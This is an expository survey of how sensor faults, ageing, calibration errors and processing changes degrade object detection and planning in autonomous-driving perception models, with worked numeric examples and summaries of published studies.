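Hu and colleagues conclude that a rolling shutter hardly affects whether a detector finds a pedestrian but makes it harder to place the bounding box exactly. The first conclusion looks sound, but the second is doubtful for walking pedestrians because the distortion is so small. The camera reads a pedestrian 160 pixels tall in 5 milliseconds, during which the pedestrian moves one centimetre, or about one pixel. A shift that small can't plausibly explain a 16-point loss. If it did, the loss should be larger for the fast pedestrians, but it is smaller.

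The labels are a more likely cause. Software labelled the global-shutter pictures, but people labelled the rolling-shutter ones by hand, and their boxes around walking pedestrians were 29 per cent smaller on average. The two sets of walking pictures look almost identical, yet a version of YOLOv8 trained only on ordinary photographs scored 0.67 on the hand-labelled set and 0.12 on the software-labelled set, at a threshold of 0.5. Rolling shutter makes the fast pedestrians lean by about ten pixels, so it may have caused part of the loss for them.

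Geometric measurement is more vulnerable to rolling shutter than object detection is. Software that locates a car by comparing lamp posts with a map relies on all image rows showing the same instant, and a lean of 14 pixels violates that assumption. The 2017 paper proposes a correction that needs only one picture. The method estimates the car's motion from the distortion, and it limits the number of unknowns by assuming that the car moves as its steering geometry dictates. The evidence consists of example pictures, one from a real car camera.

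Tracking is affected less, because an object that stays in the same rows has the same delay in every frame. If the object moves down by 100 of 1,080 rows between two frames 33 milliseconds apart, the true interval is about 35 milliseconds, and a tracker that ignores this overestimates the object's speed by about 6 per cent.

### Flickering lights

Many traffic lights and vehicle lamps use LEDs that switch on and off too quickly for people to notice. Suppose a traffic light flashes 100 times a second and stays on for 2 milliseconds each time. In bright daylight a camera may expose for only 0.12 milliseconds, the setting that worked best in Stanford's simulated bright scenes. About 79 per cent of such exposures fall entirely within the dark phase, so the traffic light looks off in most frames. An exposure longer than 8 milliseconds would always catch some light, but would overexpose the street.

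A rolling shutter adds stripes to the picture when flickering lamps light the scene. A lamp that completes two flicker cycles during a 20-millisecond readout leaves two bright bands and two dark ones.

*They See Me Rollin'* (2021) tested a worst case by placing the stripe pattern of a deliberately modulated light over the camera feed of a simulated self-driving car. In one scenario, the probability of a collision rose from 5 per cent to 47 per cent with one detector and to 67 per cent with another. An attacker times the modulation to do damage, so these figures don't estimate the effect of ordinary street lighting. The automotive camera standard IEEE P2020 covers flicker, according to Image Engineering's *Automotive Camera Testing*. Such tests describe the camera's picture and don't show how many traffic lights a detector would misread.

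### A lidar on the move

A spinning lidar takes about 0.1 seconds to make a full turn. A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres in that time, so without correction a wall at right angles to the road would appear to have a 3-metre step where the end of the sweep meets its beginning.

Motion compensation removes the step by moving every point to where it would have been at one common moment:

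corrected point = R × measured point + d

R and d describe the car's rotation and travel between the measurement and the common moment. Suppose the lidar measures a road sign 50 metres ahead, 0.04 seconds into the sweep, and the software adjusts all points to the car's position at the end of the sweep. The car travels another 1.8 metres before the sweep ends, so the software places the sign 48.2 metres away. Any error in the car's estimated motion also misplaces the points. If the estimated turning rate is wrong by one degree per second, points at 50 metres can end up about 9 centimetres to one side.

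This corrects only for the lidar's own movement. An oncoming car also moves during the sweep, but at 50 metres its front spans only two degrees of the lidar's rotation. The lidar scans that in less than a millisecond, so the car's shape stays almost intact, though its position may be up to a tenth of a second old. A lorry alongside can span 90 degrees, so at a relative speed of 30 metres per second it appears about 0.75 metres too long or too short.

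*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (Dong et al., 2023) tested detectors on recorded data corrupted in 27 ways. The motion faults (faulty motion compensation, moving objects and motion blur) did the most harm and significantly reduced every detector's accuracy. Detectors that combine lidar and camera data were more robust, while camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images. All the faults were simulated, and their ranking depends partly on how severe the researchers made each one.

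### What half a degree does

To combine sensors, software needs two kinds of stored values. Intrinsic calibration describes the inside of a sensor, such as a camera's focal length and lens distortion or the angle of each lidar beam. Extrinsic calibration describes where the sensor sits and which way it points, relative to the car or to another sensor. For a point p measured by the lidar, the position in the camera image is:

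image position = K × (R × p + t), divided by the point's distance along the camera's axis

K contains the intrinsic values, R is the rotation between lidar and camera, and t is the offset between them.

An intrinsic error scales the view. If the stored focal length is 1 per cent too long, a distance estimated from an object's apparent size is also 1 per cent too long, or half a metre at 50 metres. An extrinsic error in position stays the same size everywhere: 5 centimetres at the bracket is 5 centimetres at any range. An error in angle grows with distance:

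sideways error = distance × tan(angle error)

A yaw error (a rotation to the left or right) of 0.5 degrees shifts an object's measured position sideways by 0.44 metres at a distance of 50 metres and by 0.87 metres at 100. At 100 metres, an error of one degree moves a car's measured position from the centre of its lane to the lane marking. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) describes how, on a motorway, the software can then assign a vehicle in the car's own path to the next lane, or brake for a vehicle that is really alongside.

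Rotating a camera by half a degree barely changes its two-dimensional detections, since the picture shifts by only 17 pixels at a focal length of 2,000 pixels. But it can greatly change distance estimates that are based on where an object touches the road. For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, a point 50 metres away lies 1.72 degrees below the horizon. An uncorrected half-degree tilt changes the estimate to 39 metres if the camera tilts up, or 70 metres if it tilts down.

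A benchmark's scoring method determines whether it registers the sideways error. Seen from above, a box 1.8 metres wide that shifts sideways by 0.44 metres has an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.61 with the true box, which fails a threshold of 0.7. For a pedestrian 0.6 metres wide, the overlap is only 0.16. The nuScenes benchmark instead measures the distance between the box centres, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, so the same detection would count as correct at every threshold. Most of the misalignment tests below use nuScenes.

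### Misaligned cameras and lidars in fusion models

Fusion models attach image features to lidar points or combine both in a top-down map. If the yaw calibration between the sensors were off by half a degree, almost three quarters of the lidar points on a pedestrian 50 metres away would land on the background in the camera image.

Camera calibration errors nevertheless lower scores only modestly in tests where the lidar stays correct. *MambaFusion* (2026) rotates the cameras' stored positions and reports the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation and speed. At 0.5 degrees, a level it describes as realistic for vehicles in use, the model kept 96.7 per cent of its score. Adding a module that learns to realign the camera and lidar data raised this to 98.1 per cent. The module's advantage grew from 1.6 points with correct calibration to 6.5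 points at 2 degrees.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that TransFusion lost less than a point on average when the calibration was wrong. TransFusion uses attention, which lets the network weigh many image regions for each object, so it doesn't have to take features from one exact pixel. *FastBEVFusion* (2026) attributes its small losses to similar flexibility.

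The lidar's alignment matters more than the camera's. Tahiraj and colleagues rotated the lidar by 3 degrees in one test and the camera by 3 degrees in the opposite direction in another, so the misalignment between the two sensors was the same in both. The scores of four fusion models fell sharply when the lidar was rotated but hardly changed when the camera was. These models take an object's position mainly from the lidar, so a rotated point cloud puts every bounding box in the wrong place.

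For moving objects, timing errors between sensors resemble calibration errors. If the camera's clock is 50 milliseconds behind the lidar's, the position of a car crossing at 15 metres per second differs by 0.75 metres between the two sets of data. In the 2022 comparison, which simulated frozen frames, performance fell in proportion to the share of frozen frames. TransFusion performed well with a frozen camera but declined faster than other fusion models when the lidar froze.

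### When only cameras supply the position

BEVFormer, a widely used camera-only detector, builds a bird's-eye-view map of the surroundings. For each cell of the map, it uses the stored calibration to calculate where that cell should appear in each camera image, and collects image features around that point. If the stored camera angle is wrong, it collects features from the wrong part of the street. It can sample slightly away from the calculated point, but nothing in its design corrects the point.

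Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NCGR*, gave some of the six nuScenes cameras random errors of up to 15 degrees and 10 centimetres along each axis. They compared BEVFormer with CAPE, which depends less on exact calibration, and with their own extension of BEVFormer. The table gives the NDS.

| Cameras with errors | BEVFormer | CAPE | NCGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.464 | 0.482 |
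| 2 | 0.437 | 0.466 | 0.479 |
| 5 | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.397 |

With one of its six cameras misaligned, BEVFormer's mAP fell by a quarter, from 41.7 to 31.4, which suggests that this camera covered more than a sixth of the traffic. Which cameras are misaligned clearly matters, since CAPE did better with four misaligned cameras than with three.

These errors are far larger than ordinary drift. At 50 metres, a 15-degree error shifts a point by more than 13 metres. Pan and colleagues also drew new errors for every frame, which resembles a loose, rattling camera more than a bent bracket. A fleet operator can therefore learn from the results how such models fail, but not how much half a degree of error degrades perception.

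NCGR predicts a small shift for each calculated point and adds it before the model collects its features. When the researchers switched off the shifts in the finished model, its score with five misaligned cameras fell from 0.397 to 0.343. BEVFormer scored 0.280, so more than half of the gain over BEVFormer probably came from training with wrong calibrations. Training can also help without misaligned examples. *Leveraging Uncertainties for Deep Multi-modal Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020), an older fusion study, trained every detector on correctly aligned KITTI data but added a random sampling step to the training of some. When the researchers shifted the lidar points in the test data, the detector with sampling beat the one without it by up to nearly 20 points of AP.

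Calibration errors can degrade mapping more than object detection. *MapLightning* (2026) tests models that draw lane markings and road edges from camera images. Under the largest errors, a model that relies on the stored calibration fell from 26.7 mAP on nuScenes to 12.8 when the camera angles were wrong and to 7.5 when the camera positions were wrong. The paper's own model stayed at 35.3 throughout because it doesn't use the stored camera positions.

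That immunity is partly an artefact of the test, which changes the stored calibration values but not the images. If a bracket bent, the images themselves would shift, and a model that has learned one fixed camera position could make errors that correcting a stored value wouldn't fix. Mounting the cameras in different places on a new vehicle creates the same problem on a larger scale. All the misalignment tests above altered stored values or recorded data in software, so they don't show how often real cars reach a given error.

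### Recalibrating on the road

Heat expands sensor brackets, vibration loosens them, and a burst tyre tilts every sensor relative to the road. Replacing a windscreen puts different glass in front of the camera and can change the camera's angle, because the camera has to be refitted. A workshop can measure the new angle with printed targets, but calibrating the angle doesn't correct blur from the new windscreen.

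Online recalibration replaces the targets with ordinary traffic scenes. One early method compares edges in the camera picture with sudden jumps in distance between neighbouring lidar points. Both tend to occur at the outlines of objects, so they should coincide when the calibration is right. Newer methods train a network in three steps:

1. Take recordings from a well-calibrated car and rotate or shift the lidar points by a known random amount.
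2. Project the displaced points into the picture with the stored calibration.
3. Train the network to predict the displacement from the picture and the projected points.

On the road, the software subtracts the predicted displacement from the stored values. Some networks, such as LCCNet, repeat this several times, with each pass correcting the error left by the previous one. *BEVCALIB* (2025) makes the comparison in a shared bird's-eye-view map instead of in the camera image.

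*RC-AutoCalib* (2025) tested how well such a correction restores a detector's accuracy. It gave a radar and a camera random wrong calibrations, corrected them for each image, and ran an existing 3D detector. The mAP was only 0.27 per cent below its value with the true calibration. This is strong evidence that software can undo errors of the kind it was trained on, though the errors were again artificial.

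Comparing two sensors can't show which one has moved. Most methods learn to move the lidar points until they match the camera. If the camera has turned by half a degree, such a method turns a correct point cloud by the same amount. The data from the two sensors then match, but every object at 50 metres is 0.44 metres out of place relative to the car.

FlowCalib, a method by Tahiraj and colleagues, uses the car's motion to check the alignment of the lidar alone. When a car drives straight ahead, stationary objects should appear to approach in straight lines parallel to its path. If the lidar points half a degree to one side, the objects appear to drift sideways by about 6.5 centimetres over half a second at 15 metres per second. FlowCalib estimates the movement of every point between successive scans, and a network uses the pattern to classify the lidar as aligned or misaligned on each axis.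 The network was trained on misalignments of 0.5 to 5 degrees, so smaller drift remains untested. The method also uses the dataset's hand-drawn boxes to remove moving vehicles, and a car on the road wouldn't have those boxes.

A wrong correction may be worse than none. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) therefore first checks whether the camera and lidar are misaligned, with about 99 per cent accuracy on simulated errors and no false alarms. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) notes that when methods attach an error margin to their calibration, the margin describes the angle and position, not the effect of the remaining error on the perception task.

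### How cameras age

Ageing is better documented for cameras, because researchers have aged real ones. In *Evaluating optical performance degradation of automotive cameras under accelerated aging*, Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2026) put six series-production cameras through 2,000 cycles of thermal stress, equivalent to 80 per cent of a camera's lifetime according to an industry model. They measured how much contrast survives in a pattern of 60 line pairs per millimetre, on a scale where 1 means all of it.

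Sharpness rose over the first 250 cycles, levelled off and then declined slowly. All six cameras kept more than half of the contrast at the end. The position of best focus had moved, which suggests that the image sensor had shifted towards the lens. The changes were regular enough for a statistical model to estimate a camera's age to within 126 cycles on average. The results are reassuring about heat, but the experiment did not test the effects of stone chips, washing or years of vibration, and the cameras did not come from used cars.

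Temperature also changes focus from one hour to the next. In *Evaluation of thermally induced change in sharpness of automotive cameras*, Pandey, Unruh and colleagues heated ten lens samples from room temperature to 85 °C and found that contrast in the same fine pattern changed by about 10 per cent. Heat also tilts or deforms lens elements slightly. Kettelgerdes, Böhm and Elger found that precise recalibration can partly predict the resulting loss of sharpness, because the deformation also changes the intrinsic values.

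For *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance*, Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2025) modified a car camera so that they could defocus it by moving its image sensor up to 50 micrometres in one direction and 30 in the other. They photographed a person, a bicycle and cars at distances of 2 to 100 metres.

Detectors did well at every focus setting up to 40 metres. At 60 metres they were acceptable only if the defocus was slight, and beyond that distance they found fewer than half of the objects. Distance itself contributes to this, because a person 100 metres away covers few pixels even in perfect focus. Several detectors raised almost no false alarms. Nearly all their errors were missed objects, so a driver or engineer watching the output would see nothing odd.

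Blur impairs the detection of small objects more than large ones, as Molloy, Müller and colleagues (2024) also found in *Analysis of the Impact of Lens Blur on Safety-Critical Automotive Object Detection*. They add that a single sharpness figure can't predict the loss, because a real lens focuses differently at the centre and edge of the picture and for different colours.

Detectors lose some performance because the pictures they receive differ from those they were trained on. *SOLAS 1.1* (Jakab, Herrera Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) simulated defocus on four driving datasets, across the range that manufacturing tolerances allow. The Align DETR detector tolerated up to 20 micrometres of defocus, and training it on defocused pictures recovered the performance it lost at larger errors. Even new cameras differ in focus, so developers have a reason to train this way before any camera ages.

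The effects of defective pixels and worn coatings are less well measured. A dead pixel leaves a fixed dark or bright dot, which image processing can fill in from neighbouring pixels. Lidar lasers can permanently damage camera pixels, according to Possenti and colleagues, so one car's lidar may damage another car's camera. Wear on an anti-reflective coating strengthens flare. If a surface reflects 0.5 per cent of the light when new and 4 per cent without its coating, a ghost image formed by reflection off two such surfaces becomes 64 times brighter when both lose their coatings.

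### How lidars age

A lidar's laser loses power with age and its detector loses sensitivity. These losses multiply, so if each is 20 per cent, the signal falls by 36 per cent and the maximum range by 20 per cent. Other effects listed by Possenti and colleagues include false points from a noisier detector, dropped frames from failing timing circuits, and worn moving parts that can slow the scan or narrow the field of view. Their software simulates these faults but does not show how quickly they develop.

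Temperature can shift a lidar's measurements within a single session. *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017) reports that a spinning lidar's measured distance to a white wall 1.45 metres away drifted as the device warmed up from 27 °C, probably because heat deformed its mirror. Many lidars have built-in temperature correction, so the size of the drift depends on how well that correction fits the individual device.

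*Accelerated Real-Life (ARL) Testing and Characterization of Automotive LiDAR Sensors* (Kettelgerdes, Hillmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a test bench for long-term ageing. The bench heats and cools three short-range Continental lidars between −10 and 85 °C while they operate. At every 5 °C step, a turntable sweeps them past calibration patterns and strips that reflect 18, 50 and 80 per cent of the light. The bench records how evenly the laser spreads its power, how many pixels have failed, how noisy the distance measurements are, and whether the intrinsic calibration values have drifted.

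Sample data from the bench showed that distance accuracy depends strongly on the intensity of the returning light, so an ageing laser could reduce accuracy as well as range. The 2023 paper presents the method but no ageing results, so it gives no rate at which power falls or calibration drifts. The Continental device has no moving scanner, so ageing it would not show how bearings or mirrors wear in a spinning lidar.

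Kettelgerdes and colleagues give several reasons why such data are scarce. Manufacturers treat degradation figures as sensitive, most researchers can't afford to wear out several lidars, and no agreed ageing procedure exists. The tests are also slow. One cycle on their bench takes six hours, so running 2,000 cycles, as many as in the camera experiment, would take 500 days.

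## Why can a small sensor change cause a large loss?

Defocus in an ageing lens and a new tone curve can lower a detector's score by the same amount for different reasons. Defocus causes lost information, because the camera may no longer record the detail that distinguishes a distant pedestrian from a post. The new tone curve keeps that detail but causes training mismatch, because the detail appears in a form that was absent from the training data.

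### The retraining test

Engineers can separate the two by retraining the model on data from the changed sensor and comparing three scores: A for the old model on the old sensor, B for the old model on the new sensor, and C for the retrained model on the new sensor.

training mismatch = C − B

remaining loss = A − C

If the scores are 80, 50 and 70, the change cost 30 points, of which 20 came from training mismatch.

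Liu and colleagues found both kinds of loss in simulated street scenes. Retraining restored accuracy after a change in tone curve, which indicates a mismatch with the training data. Retraining hardly helped after a change in global exposure, so most of that loss came from missing information. A new lidar usually causes both kinds of loss, and Richter and colleagues conclude that engineers need different remedies for the gap that depends on the number of points per object and the gap that does not.

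The test is more reliable when accuracy recovers, because that means the data still contained useful information. Even then, some of the recovery may come from guesswork, as with the road behind a blot of mud. Accuracy may fail to recover only because training went badly, as it did for the Stanford model trained on 8-bit mosaic data, so C − B is a minimum estimate of the mismatch.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues ran a version of this test with ordinary photographs in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). They trained a separate network on each of several distortions. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it was trained on, so the distorted pictures evidently contained enough information to identify what they showed. Most people would find salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, similar to uniform noise, which changes every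 pixel slightly. Yet a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than chance on uniform noise.

Training on more distortions didn't solve the problem. Networks that had learned to handle eight kinds of image reached only 11 to 14 per cent accuracy on a kind of noise left out of their training. Guessing would give 6 per cent, and a network trained on that noise reached over 70 per cent.

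### Why a constant sensor teaches no invariance

Image-recognition networks can become more accurate without becoming more robust to distortion. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 distortions at five strengths to the test pictures of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The error rate on undistorted pictures fell from 43.5 per cent for AlexNet, a network from 2012, to 23.9 per cent for the later ResNet-50, but the additional error caused by the distortions hardly changed.

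The way networks learn helps explain this. In the notation x = g(s, c), a fleet with one type of camera in constant condition records every scene s with the same sensor state, c₀. Training then minimises:

training error = average over all scenes of error(f(g(s, c₀)), label)

Here f is the network. The formula includes no sensor state other than c₀, so two networks that give the same outputs for c₀ have the same training error, even if one of them fails as soon as c changes. Training therefore does not select for the network that still works after the change.

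Vision models may be fragile simply because they rely on clues that predict the correct label in training, and do worse when those clues change. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) calls this perhaps the simplest explanation. It describes an experiment in which the position of a single pixel gave away the correct label of each handwritten digit. Networks trained on these pictures did poorly once the researchers removed the pixel. Camera software could supply a similar clue by drawing a bright halo around every dark outline. A model could learn to use the halo to find pedestrians, then detect them less reliably after an update removes it.

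Networks pick up such traces. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 visual encoders, networks that convert a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. A simple classifier could tell from those numbers how strongly a picture had been compressed, sharpened or resized. For some encoders trained on captioned pictures, it was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Even with 95 per cent of each picture masked, it identified the camera's maker more than 20 per cent of the time for every caption-trained encoder, against 11 per cent for guessing.

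A further test used photos of 730 objects and scenes, each taken with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photo, the encoder had to find the other photo of the same object or scene. An encoder that was nearly perfect when the wrong candidates came from the other type of camera could fall below 85 per cent when they came from the same type as the given photo. In those failures, the encoder treated photos of two different scenes from similar cameras as more alike than photos of one scene from the two types of camera.

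However, accuracy usually fell only slightly when Ramos and colleagues processed all reference pictures one way and the test picture another. The large losses came when processing was correlated with content, so that pictures of the wrong class shared the test picture's processing. A company that introduces a second camera only in a second city creates this kind of correlation in its training data.

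Encoders trained without labels or captions were the least affected. Their training strongly alters the colours and geometry of each picture, which encourages the network to ignore such differences. When Ramos and colleagues added similar alterations to the training of an encoder that learns from captioned pictures, the traces of image processing and camera in that encoder also weakened.

### Fine detail and local shape

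Some explanations focus on which parts of a picture a network uses. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, in which low spatial frequencies form broad areas of light and dark, and high ones form sharp edges and fine texture. Noise and blur mostly affect the high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mostly affect the low ones.

Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered pictures. A classifier got more than 50 per cent right when the pictures kept only high frequencies and looked almost blank to a person. Accuracy was above 30 per cent when only the lowest frequencies were left and the pictures were simple blobs of colour. A network can therefore improve its training score by using detail that people hardly see and that a small change in the camera could alter.

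The researchers then tested normally trained networks on pictures with one wave pattern added at a time. The networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adding random noise to the training pictures made them much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest. Adversarial training, which uses small distortions calculated to cause errors, also made them more sensitive to the lowest frequencies, and it reduced accuracy under the strongest loss of contrast from 86 to 55 per cent. Training a model to tolerate a noisy sensor could therefore make it less accurate when a hazy windscreen lowers contrast.

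Frequency doesn't explain every loss. When Yin and colleagues trained a network with noise that matched the frequencies of fog, accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent.

A better-known explanation is that convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns, rely on texture where people rely on shape. Geirhos and colleagues concluded this in 2019 from pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the texture in those pictures still contained pieces of outline and filled the background. They instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 pictures, smoothing surfaces to reduce texture and shuffling the squares of a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. The table shows the percentage of normal accuracy that remained.

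| Viewer | Texture reduced | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98 | 76 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 28 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 62 | 95 |
| MobileNetV3 | 76 | 22 | 86 |
| CLIP, transformer version | 95 | 76 | 98 |

The older ResNet-50 relied much more on local shape than on texture. This matters for cameras because demosaicing, sharpening and defocus all alter small edges. But the comparison probably understates the role of texture, because shuffling a picture alters it far more than any normal processing does, while the smoothing left about half of the texture in place.

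The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, so the difference between 28 and 62 per cent comes from training. But good training recipes don't help every network equally. MobileNetV3, a small network suited to devices with little computing power, kept only 22 per cent.

### Stored averages that no longer fit

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a steady range. For each feature, such a layer calculates:

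normalised value = γ × (z − μ) ÷ √(σ² + ε) + β

Here z is the feature's raw response, μ and σ² are its mean and variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β. During training, the layer calculates μ and σ² from the current batch of images. After training, it uses stored values from the training data.

Suppose a feature responds to vertical edges, with a stored mean of 10 and a stored variance of 4, and let γ = 1 and β = 0. A pedestrian's outline gives a response of 14, which becomes (14 − 10) ÷ 2 = 2. Now an update softens the picture, so that every response z becomes 0.5z + 2. The outline gives 9, and the true mean and variance are now 7 and 1. The layer still uses the stored values and outputs (9 − 10) ÷ 2 = −0.5. Many networks then replace negative numbers with zero, so later layers lose this feature's response to the outline. With the new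 mean and variance, the result would be (9 − 7) ÷ 1 = 2, as before.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested this correction on ImageNet-C in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. They recalculated the means and variances from the distorted pictures, without using labels or changing the rest of the network. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2 to 50.7 per cent, and it reached 48.6 per cent with only eight pictures at a time. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also reports a significant gain from a few pictures.

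ResNet-50 classifies about 76 per cent of clean pictures correctly, so the correction recovered just under a third of the loss. Results from networks without stored averages confirm that other causes matter more. On a scale where AlexNet's error on distorted pictures is 100, the ordinary ResNet-50 had an error of 76.7 and the corrected one 62.2. A version that calculates its averages afresh for each picture had an error of 72.4, only slightly better than the ordinary one.

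The correction also assumes that the change shifts and scales each feature the same way everywhere in the picture. A new tone curve may come close to this, but flare in one corner doesn't.

### Learned geometry

A network can also learn to rely on the sensor staying in the same position. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) tested MonoDepth, a network that estimates distance from one picture, by pasting cars into street scenes from KITTI. Shrinking a car but leaving its wheels at the same height in the picture did not change the estimated distance. When the car was moved up the picture without being shrunk, the estimate increased by almost the right amount.

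MonoDepth therefore relies mainly on where an object touches the road. On flat ground, the distance is:

distance = focal length × camera height ÷ pixels below the horizon

The focal length and camera height were constant in the training data, so the network didn't have to learn to measure them. Suppose such a network is trained with a camera 1.5 metres above the road, and engineers then mount the camera at 1.2 metres. If the network doesn't correct for the change, it estimates that a car 40 metres away is 50 metres away.

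Van Dijk and de Croon found that the network they tested partly corrects for camera tilt. Its depth maps reflected 60 per cent of the natural movement of the horizon and 71 per cent of larger shifts produced by cropping. With a camera 1.5 metres above the road, an uncorrected half-degree tilt would put an object 50 metres away at 39 or 70 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. Correcting 70 per cent of the tilt would change those estimates to 46 or 55 metres.

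MonoDepth also needs a strong edge where an object meets the ground, so processing that weakens the shadow under a car could harm the network's distance estimates even if the camera hasn't moved. The experiments cover only this network, which is now old.

Lidar detectors learn similar constants. These include assumptions about the scene, such as the typical car size that Wang and colleagues identified, and about the sensor, such as the point density that Wei and colleagues matched.

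### What still holds for newer models

Much of the early evidence comes from classifiers trained on about 1.2 million photographs. Far larger training sets contain pictures from many cameras in many conditions, so the sensor is no longer constant. Schneider and colleagues found that recalculating the averages brought little or no benefit to networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. It changed the error of one network from 51.7 to 51.6 and made a larger one slightly worse. Most transformers, the design behind many recent models, don't store such averages.

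*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are fairly robust to many common distortions, and suggests that this is because their training data already contain them. Noise, blur and snow affect the models more. In a test on 100 photographs, *Align & Invert* (2025) found that the features DINOv2, a widely used encoder, produced for heavily blurred photographs stayed close to those of the unblurred versions. This is encouraging, but a small pedestrian occupies little of a picture and could disappear without much changing the average across the whole picture.

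Size alone doesn't make a model robust, according to *VLM-RobustBench* (2026). *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites tests of 84 versions of CLIP in which the encoder's design strongly affected sensitivity to blur. It also cites evidence that CLIP's descriptions of different pictures become more alike as distortion increases, which makes the classes harder to separate.

The explanation based on stored averages has therefore weakened the most for current models, and well-trained networks now rely less on local shape. The argument about constant sensors still holds, since Ramos and colleagues found camera traces in modern encoders. It probably matters most for lidar models, because lidar training data are much less varied than internet photographs.

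### A driving model that explains its plans

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, NVIDIA, May 2026) tests Alpamayo R1, a current driving model with 10 billion parameters. The model uses images from several cameras and the car's recent motion to plan a path of 64 points over 6.4 seconds. It also writes a short explanation, such as that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking.

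They ran the model on 1,996 recorded scenes, first with clean pictures and then under eight conditions. On clean pictures, its planned positions were an average of 2.00 metres from those of the recorded drive. The table gives the increase in this error, the share of explanations that changed by at least one word, and the share of paths that deviated from the clean-picture path by more than 5 metres on the paper's measure.

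| Condition | Added error (m) | Explanation changed (%) | Deviation over 5 m (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, strength 10 | 0.01 | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| Noise, strength 30 | 0.07 | 35.0 | 48.5 |
| Noise, strength 50 | 0.15 | 45.4 | 61.0 |
| Noise, strength 70 | 0.30 | 52.7 | 70.6 |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 0.05 | 39.0 | 51.7 |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 0.06 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Light fog | 0.06 | 16.9 | 18.1 |
| Heavy fog | 0.09 | 33.8 | 47.3 |

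(Fog is part of the scene. The noise and brightness conditions can represent sensor-side shifts, such as a noisier sensor or a bad exposure.)

The average error increases only slightly even though many paths change, because the changes partly cancel out. The paths planned from clean pictures are already 2 metres off on average, so a changed path can be better or worse. The smallest increases are also within the variation between experiments. When the test was repeated for another comparison, noise of strength 30 gave an error of 1.97 metres, slightly lower than the 2.01 metres for clean pictures.

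The deviations are smaller than they sound. The paper's formula squares the differences at all 64 points, adds them up and takes the square root. If the difference is the same at every point, a deviation of 5 metres means about 0.6 metres per point. The formula therefore doesn't support Priyadershi and Frtunikj's description of 5 metres as enough to cross several lanes.

The main finding is that the model's planned path deviated more when its explanation changed. The average deviation was 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same, or roughly 2.7 and 0.5 metres per point. In one example, the explanation no longer mentioned the vehicle ahead, and the model planned to continue in its lane on the grounds that nothing needed attention. Its stated confidence was the same for noisy images as for clean ones. Error increased most at stop signals and when following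 another vehicle.

Used as an alarm, a changed explanation caught 65 per cent of deviations over 5 metres, and 83 per cent of the alarms were correct. But the alarm needs a clean version of each picture for comparison, which a car on the road doesn't have. The link between changed explanations and deviations also doesn't prove that bad reasoning causes bad paths, because faulty perception may cause both. The model also picks its words partly at random. The researchers fixed the random seed, but a tiny change in the picture can still change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Running clean pictures with several seeds would show how much of the instability comes from random word choice.

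Six standard filters, including blurring and JPEG compression, hardly helped. The best one reduced the average deviation of about 22 metres by 0.7 metres. The filters appeared to help badly affected cases and harm mildly affected ones, which the researchers attribute to smoothing being a further change to the image. Chance may explain part of that pattern, because extreme values tend to be closer to the average when measured again.

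All the distortions were artificial. The car also never drove the planned path, so the study can't show whether errors would build up or correct themselves.

### When is the loss sharp?

Many sensor changes cause almost no loss, such as new colour filters in the Stanford tests or 80 lidar beams instead of 128 in tests by Cui and colleagues. In the simulated streets of Fang and colleagues, replacing a 64-beam lidar with a 40-beam model caused a loss of about one point, but replacing it with a 32-beam model caused a loss of 36. The difference between two sensors' data sheets is therefore a poor guide to the loss.

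Damage can also grow gradually. Priyadershi and Frtunikj fit a straight line to the effect of noise on Alpamayo R1, but they tested only four noise levels, too few to show whether the relationship is linear. In their data, the first 50 units of noise added 0.15 metres of error, and the next 20 added another 0.15 metres.

A small drop in a detector's confidence can remove an object from its output entirely. A detector in a car typically discards every box whose confidence is below a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. If a sensor change lowers the confidence for a pedestrian from 0.55 to 0.45, the planning software no longer receives that pedestrian's box.

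The effect on a group of objects depends on how close their scores already are to the threshold. Suppose a detector gives each pedestrian a raw score and keeps those above 0. Scores for distant pedestrians average 1 and scores for near ones average 4, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A sensor change that lowers every score by 1 reduces the share of distant pedestrians detected from 84 to 50 per cent, while the share of near pedestrians detected stays above 99.8 per cent.

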